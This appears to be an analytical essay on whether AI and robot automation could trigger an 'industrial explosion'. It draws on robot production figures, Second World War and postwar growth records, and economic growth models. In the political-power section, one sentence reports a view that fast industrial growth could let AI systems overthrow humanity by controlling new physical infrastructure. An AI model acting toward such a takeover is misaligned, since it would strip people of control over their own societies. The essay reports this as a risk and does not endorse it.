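The American start-up Figure has delivered 350 units of its latest robot. According to the trade site CNMRA, it increased capacity 24-fold in 120 days, from one robot a day to one an hour. But the site also expects output of about 55 a week, so the line apparently runs for about 55 hours a week. If one robot a day meant five to seven a week, weekly output rose eight- to elevenfold, which is still fast. At 55 a week, Figure would make almost 2,900 robots a year, about as many as Unitree ships in two months.

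Falling investment and export licensing could slow the next stage of growth in robot production. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that investment in Chinese humanoid firms fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October. From 29 December 2026, Chinese makers will need licences to export large legged robots and robot joints, which could hurt Western firms that buy joints in China.

### How many robots do useful work?

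Few humanoid robots work in production. IDC found that more than 85 per cent of those deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours, which leaves at most 2,700 for other uses. According to Counterpoint, 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. The upper limit for humanoids working in production by the middle of 2026 is therefore nearly 7,000.

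The number doing paid productive work is lower, because many of these robots are in trials. AgiBot, the largest maker, says it has more than 1,000 robots working in Chinese factories. Musk said in January that Tesla was not using Optimus in its factories "in a material way", and the first robots from Fremont will collect training data. The total is therefore probably a few thousand, though nobody publishes a count.

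Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. A robot that dances in a theme park, for example, earns money but makes nothing that a robot factory needs. Industrial arms do far more to supply robot factories, but output of these arms takes eight years to double.

### When robots help to build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots could speed up their own production. They expect it to matter only after the first few waves of factories, although Counterpoint Research reports in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* that Tesla and Figure already plan to use robots on their production lines.

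Staffing would be the easiest step to automate. If one robot replaces four workers, as Binder assumes, 10,000 to 30,000 capable robots, or about one day's output, could run factories that make 10 million robots a year. Even if the factories needed 800,000 workers, a week's output of robots could replace them. But this would save little time, because people can learn these jobs during construction.

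Robot crews could shorten construction by working through the night, especially in the West, where construction takes longest. Qualification would be harder to speed up, since engineers have to build robots, test them and correct the process. Copying a line that already works saves most of this effort. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first robot workstation running in a customer's factory, but only one to two weeks for each later copy. Copying robot factories might save time in a similar way, whether or not robots build them.

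The largest gain is in making parts. Robots could run a reducer factory's machines at all hours, so a plant that now works 40 hours a week could make up to four times as much. That gain comes only once, and it is smaller for the many plants that already run longer. A 10- to 30-fold increase would still take many more gear-cutting and grinding machines, so robots would also have to expand the machine-tool industry, as they would in a closed loop.

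How soon robot production could speed up depends partly on the robots sold before the breakthrough. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, roughly 200,000 humanoids would exist by the end of 2027. If new software could turn all of them into capable workers, they could help with the first wave of factories in 2028. But many of today's humanoids are small models for shows and laboratories, and may be too weak or clumsy for factory work. If makers have to build new bodies first, large numbers of capable robots would not arrive until 2029, and most of the extra output would come after 2030.

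## The fastest industrial expansions on record

Humanoid output now doubles every six or seven months, and output of other products has grown just as fast when a government badly needed them. In the Second World War, American tank production doubled about every five and a half months, and the machine-tool industry doubled about once a year. But no industrial economy has sustained a doubling time much below four years. A small industry can draw workers, steel and factory space from the rest of the economy, while a whole economy has to expand mostly out of its own output.

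### Tanks, planes and rubber

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product, and compared how much output multiplied each year before and after. If output multiplies by m each year, it doubles in 0.693/ln m years:

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber, US, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 5.4 months |
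| Tanks, US, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.6 months |
| Fighter planes, US, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Tanks, Soviet Union, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| Artillery shells, US and EU, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, world, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |

A separate count supports the American tank figure. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) gives 309 tanks for 1940 and 29,500 for 1943, which is also a doubling every five and a half months. The drone figure is harder to interpret because it is a world average, and growth in Ukraine was probably much faster. Denain and Rivière report that production there went from artisan workshops to over 2 million drones a year.

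Synthetic rubber ranks first in the table because it started from almost nothing. Its annual multiplier of 4.65 means a 467-fold rise in four years, which no established industry could achieve. Building the rubber industry still took four years, even with the government paying for 97 per cent of the construction.

Tank makers had a different advantage because they could convert the existing car industry. According to the U.S. Department of War, American factories made about 3 million cars in 1941 and only 139 more during the rest of the war. Chrysler alone switched to making 35 kinds of military equipment. War spending rose from less than 2 per cent of national output in 1939 to 40 per cent in 1944, so weapons production could multiply many times while total output grew by about half.

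Aircraft makers had to build far more new factories. The industry's floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to 167 million in 1943. Annual production of military planes rose almost 16-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling once a year. The planes also got bigger, so their total weight rose 45-fold, doubling about every nine months. The workforce grew by a similar factor, from fewer than 47,000 people in 1939 to 2.1 million in 1944, according to American Machinist. A whole country could not increase its workforce 45-fold, as an industry can if it starts small enough.

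Most of these expansions ended because the customer had enough of the product. The army cut back on medium tanks before the war was over. Output of magnesium, used in incendiary bombs, reached nearly 50 times its 1939 level in 1944, but planned production for 1945 was less than a fifth of the peak monthly rate.

### The machines that make machines

Machine tools make parts for other machine tools, so they test the closed loop better than tanks do. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* reports that American toolmakers' deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, a doubling time of just under a year. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives a slightly lower trade association figure of $775 million for 1941, with $1.5 billion expected in 1942.

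In December 1942 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, announced that machine tool output was fifteen times that of 1939. But the announcement, as printed in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942), also said that toolmakers would need nine months to fill just over a billion dollars of orders. That implies output of roughly $1.4 billion a year, which is seven times the 1939 figure rather than fifteen. On that basis, output doubled every 13 months for three years.

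Growth is slower when measured by the number of machines. Rosenblatt (2018) reports that production rose from 34,000 machine tools in 1938 to 307,000 in 1942, doubling every 15 months. The 1942 figure may be too high. American Machinist's *Machining for freedom* describes a firm that made 17,511 machines that year, one in every twelve made in the country, which implies a total of about 210,000 and a doubling time of 18 months. A doubling time of 12 to 18 months fits all these figures except the fifteenfold increase.

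Toolmakers quadrupled their deliveries in two years partly by hiring, which raised their workforce from 43,000 to 110,000. They also worked longer hours and subcontracted work to other firms. The company that made one tool in twelve had 150 subcontractors. It had started expanding in 1938, during a recession, because its managers expected a war.

Most of its competitors were more cautious. TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* says that toolmakers resisted pressure to expand. Rosenblatt explains that many had paid for new capacity in the First World War and were left with empty plants. The government eventually financed 35 new machine-tool factories and equipment for 131 other plants. The toolmakers' fears were reasonable, since their output peaked in 1942, as soon as the new arms factories had the tools they needed.

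*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* presents Binder's model of the conversion to maximum growth, in which output of machinery and of primary metals doubles within months. During the Second World War, with government money and no shortage of orders, machine tool output took a year or more to double. American aluminium output rose sixfold between 1939 and 1943, doubling every 19 months. Steel output in 1944 was only a third higher than in 1940, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). The steel figure understates what was possible, because the Board chose not to use some new steelworks that were ready at the start of 1944. With robots, toolmakers could also have staffed their plants day and night. Still, the model's first few months look faster than anything these industries have done.

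Peacetime industries have occasionally grown at a similar pace. World sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 3 million in 2020 to 14 million in 2023, doubling every 16 months, and battery production grew along with them. Yearly solar installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to around 450 in 2023, doubling every 2.8 years, and nearly doubled in 2023 alone. Growth in both slowed after that. Chinese factories could by then produce far more solar panels than the world was buying, so a lack of factories did not cause the slowdown in solar.

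### Whole economies

Steel and electricity are useful for comparing countries because a tonne or a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere. The American figure below is an index of all industrial production except construction.

| Economy | Measure | Period | Rise | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Industrial production | 1939–44 | 2.2 times | 4.4 years |
| Soviet Union | Steel | 1928–40 | 4.3 times | 5.7 years |
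| Soviet Union | Electricity | 1928–40 | Almost 10 times | 3.7 years |
| Japan | Steel | 1950–73 | 25 times | 5 years |
| China | Steel | 1990–2020 | 16 times | 7.5 years |
| China | Steel, fastest years | 2000–07 | 3.8 times | 3.6 years |

The American index comes from FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Gropman says in one place that industrial output doubled and in another that it tripled. Yearly growth in FRED's *Production* series peaked at 26 per cent in 1941, a pace that would double output in three years. Growth was 21 per cent in 1943 but fell to 8 per cent in 1944. By 1946, after the war, output was 26 per cent below its peak.

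Gropman argues that America's wartime expansion was no miracle, since industrial output rose by 45 per cent from 1941 to 1944 and by almost as much, 38 per cent, from 1921 to 1924. But output had fallen by 23 per cent in the year to 1921, so much of the later growth was recovery. Starting the wartime count in 1941 also leaves out two of the expansion's best years. Gropman's stronger point is that the country could put idle people to work, which an economy already at full capacity could not do. American industry produced no more in 1939 than it had ten years earlier, and 8 million people were still unemployed in 1940.

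Official Soviet statistics show industrial output rising by about 17 per cent a year from 1928 to 1940, but most Western recalculations put the rate closer to 10 per cent. The official index used prices from 1926–27, when machinery was scarce and expensive, so it gave too much weight to the fastest-growing industries. Steel tonnage, which doesn't depend on prices, tripled between 1932 and 1937, doubling roughly every three years. It then barely rose before the German invasion, as purges removed experienced managers and rearmament took more of the country's resources. The early growth depended on imported machinery, which the state paid for partly by exporting grain during a famine.

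Japan and China grew for much longer. Investment reached more than a third of Japanese output by the early 1970s and has exceeded 40 per cent of Chinese output for most of the past two decades. Japan's boom ended with the oil crisis of 1973, when its firms had already adopted most of the more advanced technology from abroad. Chinese steel output has fallen since 2020, when the long housing boom was ending.

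### Is the record a ceiling?

Binder thinks not, because nobody could manufacture workers in any of these economies. The American figures support this up to a point. Manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million in 1944, which would have raised output by 63 per cent if output per worker had not changed. By 1944, the War Production Board considered manpower the only really tight resource. The shortage was more of particular skills in particular places than of people in general. On the West Coast, for example, a third of the shipyards were behind schedule in June 1943 and every production centre lacked workers.

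But the fastest-growing economies had workers to spare. The United States had its unemployed, and the Soviet Union, Japan and China each had tens of millions of people on farms who could move to factories. For years, employers in those countries could get more labour without waiting for the population to grow. Their workforce could not expand as freely as one made of robots, but it was not fixed either, and output still took more than three years to double.

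Consumption explains part of the gap. In the 2000s, China reinvested roughly 40 per cent of its output and grew by about 10 per cent a year. Suppose 5 per cent of its capital wore out each year. The one-good formula, g = sA − d, then gives

A = (0.10 + 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.375

If China had reinvested everything, growth would have been 0.375 − 0.05 = 0.325 per year, and the economy would have doubled in just over two years. This calculation is crude, but it is based on what an economy did rather than on a table of what its industries buy. The mix of investment could easily explain the remaining difference from Binder's 14 months. Much of China's investment went into flats, roads and railways, which a closed loop would need less of. China's plants also did not all run through the night.

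Wartime America was even further from maximum growth. Spending on new plant and other facilities peaked at $21.8 billion in 1942, about a ninth of the country's 1944 output. Most other output went to weapons, which added no productive capacity, and to consumers, whose spending rose during the war. The war is therefore better evidence of how quickly a country can change what it makes than of how quickly industry can reproduce itself.

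Construction lags do not account for the gap either. The largest American projects took up to two years to come into operation, which means an average lag of about one year. With Binder's rate of 0.70 before lags, the earlier lag formula gives growth of 0.45 per year and a doubling time of 18 months. An automated economy that already had the right mix of industries could therefore grow almost three times as fast as the Americans did in 1942, even if it built no faster than they did.

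In Binder's model of the conversion to that mix, the first doubling of electricity takes four to six years, including construction delays. That is within the range of experience, since Soviet electricity doubled in 3.7 years and American industrial production in 4.4. The Soviet power system was tiny in 1928, however, so its growth is not strong evidence that a large system could expand as fast. The model's later doublings, one every year or so, have no precedent. The historical record is therefore a much better guide to the first few years of full automation than to the years after that.

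### What automation would remove

Robots would remove the shortage of workers and the limits on working hours, along with some less obvious costs. In 1944 the largest category of American construction spending was roads, housing, schools, hospitals and other services, which war industry needed partly to support its workers. A shortage of skills would be harder to remove, because AI would first have to acquire them. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, recalled that few parts of the country had the craftsmen to build machine tools.

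Other delays would remain in some form. A factory can't start until its tools arrive, and the toolmaker can't deliver until its own suppliers do. TIME reported in 1942 that the weapons then in use came from plants that had opened in 1941, with tools ordered in late 1940. Robots could shorten each of these steps, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lists some processes, such as conditioning catalysts, that take a minimum time however much labour is available.

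Automation also would not remove the need to forecast demand. In the summer of 1944, aircraft companies expected the war in Europe to end soon and cut their orders for aluminium sheet, so the mills laid off workers. In December the Germans counterattacked, orders jumped, and the mills could not rehire fast enough. Robots would still have been in the mills, which would have solved the labour shortage but not the forecasting error that led to it. In an economy that doubles every year, a wrong forecast about which plants to build would do more damage.

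Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the wartime cases overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks, so firms would have a stronger incentive to solve every shortage. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, while a peacetime boom would have to rely on firms like the toolmakers of 1940.

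Davidson and Hadshar suggest that, before robots take over, AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold if office workers also moved into manual jobs. This is the forecast that the historical record supports least. American industry increased output by a factor of 2.2 in five years of war, when it could hire from a large pool of unemployed people. A tenfold increase would also need far more factory capacity, since running today's factories around the clock would only about double their output. Some of the gain may be achievable, but most of it would have to wait for new factories.

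## The case for an industrial explosion and the objections

The growth calculations show what an automated economy could do. To argue that an industrial explosion will happen, one also needs claims about AI, robots and the people who own them. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, described robot factories that multiply in a 2023 podcast interview. Davidson and Hadshar developed the idea in 2025, and Binder added the most detailed calculations in 2026. The argument runs roughly as follows:

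1. AI becomes able to direct all the physical work that industry needs.
2. The robots that carry out this work are cheap to build.
3. With robots in place of workers, industrial capital can reproduce itself in about a year.
4. The owners reinvest much of the output.
5. No material, fuel or component runs short until the economy is several times larger.

Binder supports the first step by arguing that an AI able to do every remote job, from animation to mechanical engineering, must already be good at real-time control and at predicting how objects move. There is also good evidence that robot hands are not the main obstacle. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. But these people had spent a lifetime learning how objects behave, and AI might not learn the same from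 computer work.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and improves rapidly, to come before an industrial explosion. Cognitive work leaves documents and recordings to train on, and AI can do it without handling physical objects. Developers can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, while building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency.

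For a while, then, there would be plenty of AI engineers and managers but few robots. In this first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold. Better-directed workers would double it, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. (The product is 12, which they round down.)

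These factors probably overlap, since good workers are part of what makes a firm productive. Binder's own series assumes a gain of about 12 per cent in manufacturing for the gap between average and leading plants, not a tripling. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay objected that its estimate was too low, because the best workers may be many times better than average. One study they cite puts the rarest workers at 25 times the median, but advice would not let a bricklayer lay 25 times as many bricks.

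In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work until they close the loop. The third stage is nanotechnology, where tiny machines build things faster than large ones can. Davidson accepted a reader's suggestion that industry might skip the robots and go straight to nanotechnology or engineered organisms. Binder's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology or an intelligence explosion.

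### Growth without new ideas

In standard growth theory, rich countries need new ideas to keep growing, because extra machines are of little use without extra workers. How little depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, and the critical value is 1. Suppose output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is machines, L is labour and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Start with one unit of each, so that output is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5 (ρ = −1), output can never exceed 2, however many machines the owners add. If it is 2 (ρ = 0.5), every extra machine adds at least a quarter of a unit of output forever, even if the number of workers never changes. Reinvestment alone can then sustain growth, provided it exceeds wear.

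Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at no more than 1. They find that raising it above 1 in production would speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, even without further invention.

Automating research alone is less certain to cause an explosion. One estimate for the whole economy implies that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 26 per cent. If production still needs people, output also rises by 26 per cent, which pays for only 26 per cent more automated research, so the feedback fades. Returns to research have been much higher in chips and software, so an explosion could still start there.

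*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another route, in which machines and workers can remain complements at any level of automation. A larger economy generates more data, and the data let machines take over more tasks. In this model, accumulating either data or capital alone gives finite growth, but accumulating both makes output infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that, but the result shows how strongly data and capital accumulation could reinforce each other.

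Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how cheap artificial workers have to be. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. In their model without technical progress, an economy reaches that rate if it invests at least this share of its output:

s = (c / $150,000)^0.7

Here c is the cost of the equipment that replaces one worker. If that equipment is only $15,000 of computing, with no robot body, the required share is 20 per cent, close to what Western countries have historically saved. Adding a $30,000 robot for every worker raises the share to 43 per cent, and a $100,000 robot raises it to 83 per cent. If each $30,000 robot replaces four workers, as Binder assumes, the share is 27 per cent.

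Robot costs matter more in Erdil and Besiroglu's model than in Binder's input-output model because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that labour, human or artificial, always accounts for 70 per cent of costs. In Binder's model, labour becomes a small share of costs when it is cheap.

### If people must still do one task in twenty

One objection is that machines may be unable to do some tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. In an economy of 100 workers, for example, the number doing that task could rise from 5 to 100.

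Erdil and Besiroglu's formulas let us test this more generally. If people must do a share f of tasks, and machines supply all the others without limit, output can rise by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0, every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
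| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |

Binder's 20-fold figure is therefore the most pessimistic case for a 5 per cent share. It allows just over four doublings, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

However, the calculation assumes that anyone can do any task. If only half of the 95 freed workers could learn the remaining task, the limit would be about tenfold. If the task were getting a new chip factory to work, and only the engineers who do it now knew how, output could not grow until they had trained others. Binder's reply therefore works for driving or inspection, but not for rare skills that take years to learn.

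The share of tasks left to people could also be larger than 5 per cent, because owners who did not trust AI systems to act unsupervised might keep people involved in many decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it quite plausible that this would block explosive growth if people kept a quarter of tasks and σ were about 1/3. Even then, the table leaves room for three doublings, though they could take decades.

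People remain necessary indefinitely only under stricter conditions. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), high but finite automation costs can be enough if the supply of computing is limited. If computing grows without limit, at least one essential physical task must be impossible to automate with any amount of it.

### Expensive services and cheap steel

Economists often expect cost disease to slow growth. When manufacturing becomes more productive, wages rise everywhere. Services such as childcare still take as many hours as before, so they become more expensive. Spending then shifts towards these services, and GDP growth slows.

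Binder accepts that people prefer humans for some services but denies that this limits physical output, because industrial plants such as steelworks do not use personal services like babysitting as inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu add that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if a preference for human services held back measured output.

This reply is right as long as industry does not need the slow services. If the law requires a human inspector to approve every building, inspection becomes one of the tasks left to people, and the limits in the table apply to construction.

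How fast consumption grows depends on how well machines can substitute for people. In an intermediate case that Trammell and Korinek describe, where the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of the machine stock. If that fraction were one third and the machine stock grew at a rate of 0.6 per year, consumption would grow at 0.2 per year, far faster than it does today but much slower than industry.

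### Who would buy the output?

In a fast-growing loop, most output is machines and buildings, which industry buys from itself. But investors want new factories only if someone will eventually want what those factories make. Binder replies that bringing everyone in the world up to a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double more than three times before further growth required people to want things that even wealthy Americans don't have.

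If the machines' owners receive nearly all the income, however, poor people could still need houses without being able to pay for them. Demand would then depend on taxes and transfers, or on what the owners want, though governments might buy weapons almost without limit. A lack of demand is therefore a weak objection to the first few doublings, but a better one to the claim that growth would continue until it reached physical limits.

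Too much consumption would also slow growth. In a discussion of the essay, Davidson acknowledged that its estimates implicitly assume full reinvestment, and that doublings would take five times as long if people continued to consume 80 per cent of output.

The shift of income from workers to owners could raise or lower saving. Edhan and Hellman warn that it would reduce saving out of wages. But Trammell and Korinek point to evidence that people who live mainly on wages now save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital, so the shift could raise total saving. Retired people who own much of the capital, however, may prefer to spend it.

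Edhan and Hellman's objection is strongest early on, when there are few robots to earn income. In their model, as artificial labour accumulates, it always adds to the savings available from sources other than wages.

### Slow adoption and deliberate restraint

Businesses usually take years to adopt a new technology. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster than machines such as cars did, because hiring them would be more like hiring skilled people. One Epoch AI researcher said in a conversation with colleagues that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared. That evidence comes from software, which customers can start using the same day, whereas a firm that wants robots has to wait for someone to build them.

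Automation could be slow enough to prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising 10,000-fold over 80 years, or 12 per cent a year. But they think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, and the same increase over that period would mean growth of 26 to 36 per cent a year. Most of the growth would also come near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

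Governments could also forbid the build-up. Binder doubts they could stop it for long, because factories and profits would move to whichever state or country allowed it. The same competition would put pressure on countries that chose to grow more slowly.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a parallel with Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial lead by restricting the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This shows that one country could not keep a valuable technology to itself, but it is weaker evidence about whether countries could agree to limit a technology they all feared.

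Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, rather than to nuclear power, which regulation held back. An automated industrial economy has some features of both. It would be valuable in war, but it would also need mines, power lines and huge factories, which inspectors could find far more easily than software. Local planning rules could also slow construction, even without a treaty.

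Several of Davidson and Hadshar's readers worried more about what would happen without restraint than about whether restraint was possible. One doubted that any rainforest would survive and proposed treaties to limit how much nature a country could turn into industry. Davidson said the essay was about whether such growth was feasible and did not claim it would be good.

### Military and political power

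Advocates care about the speed of growth partly because weapons are physical goods. Binder argues that a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a much more populous one without it, and that a two-year lead would mean four times the production if output doubled every year. The advantage would be smaller at first, because converting an economy takes time and total output might not double even once in two years.

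In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 conversation, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one. One plausible advantage for such a state is that it can hold down consumption and override objections to new factories.

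The conversation's summary suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead. Thirty years is roughly how long output per person now takes to double in a rich country, where most growth comes from better technology. An economy that doubled by copying its factories could make twice as many weapons, but they would be no more advanced. The comparison therefore holds only if the larger economy's research also produces much better technology.

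Within countries, Binder fears that governments would no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, and could ignore them as some oil-rich governments do now. Davidson and Hadshar add that rapid industrial growth could let AI systems overthrow humanity sooner, since many ways of doing so would require control of new physical infrastructure. These conclusions depend on both who controls the machines and how fast they multiply.

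### Possible or likely?

Most economists' forecasts are far lower. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would add only about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. The estimate therefore does not contradict the growth calculations, which begin with full automation. The disagreement is mainly about whether and when AI will be able to do all the work.

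Some models that include extensive automation have given very early dates for rapid growth. GATE's default scenario had world output growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which astonished the economists who discussed it on the podcast episode *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*. A model can be correct that automation would speed up growth but badly wrong about the timing.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to block it. Yet they put the chance of such growth this century at about even, given AI that can do nearly all work. Several weak objections can add up. For example, if five independent objections each had a 15 per cent chance of being decisive and four more each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance that none was decisive would be only 36 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to succeed or fail together,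 which makes it more likely that all of them fail.

Their estimate is a judgement about measured GDP. Because physical output could explode without GDP doing so, the probability of an industrial explosion is somewhat higher than their figure. But they assume that AI can do nearly all work, and without that assumption the probability is lower.

Vasco Grilo's complaint that Binder's analysis provides little evidence about likelihood is fair. Input-output tables can show that an automated economy could double in about a year, but not when AI will be able to do physical work, how much its owners will save or what governments will allow.

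Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 showed little sign of an approaching explosion, even in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. They add that if automated research came first, the change could be too sudden for economic statistics to give much warning. An explosion that began with factories should be easier to see coming, because orders for machine tools and power equipment would have to rise years before total output doubled.
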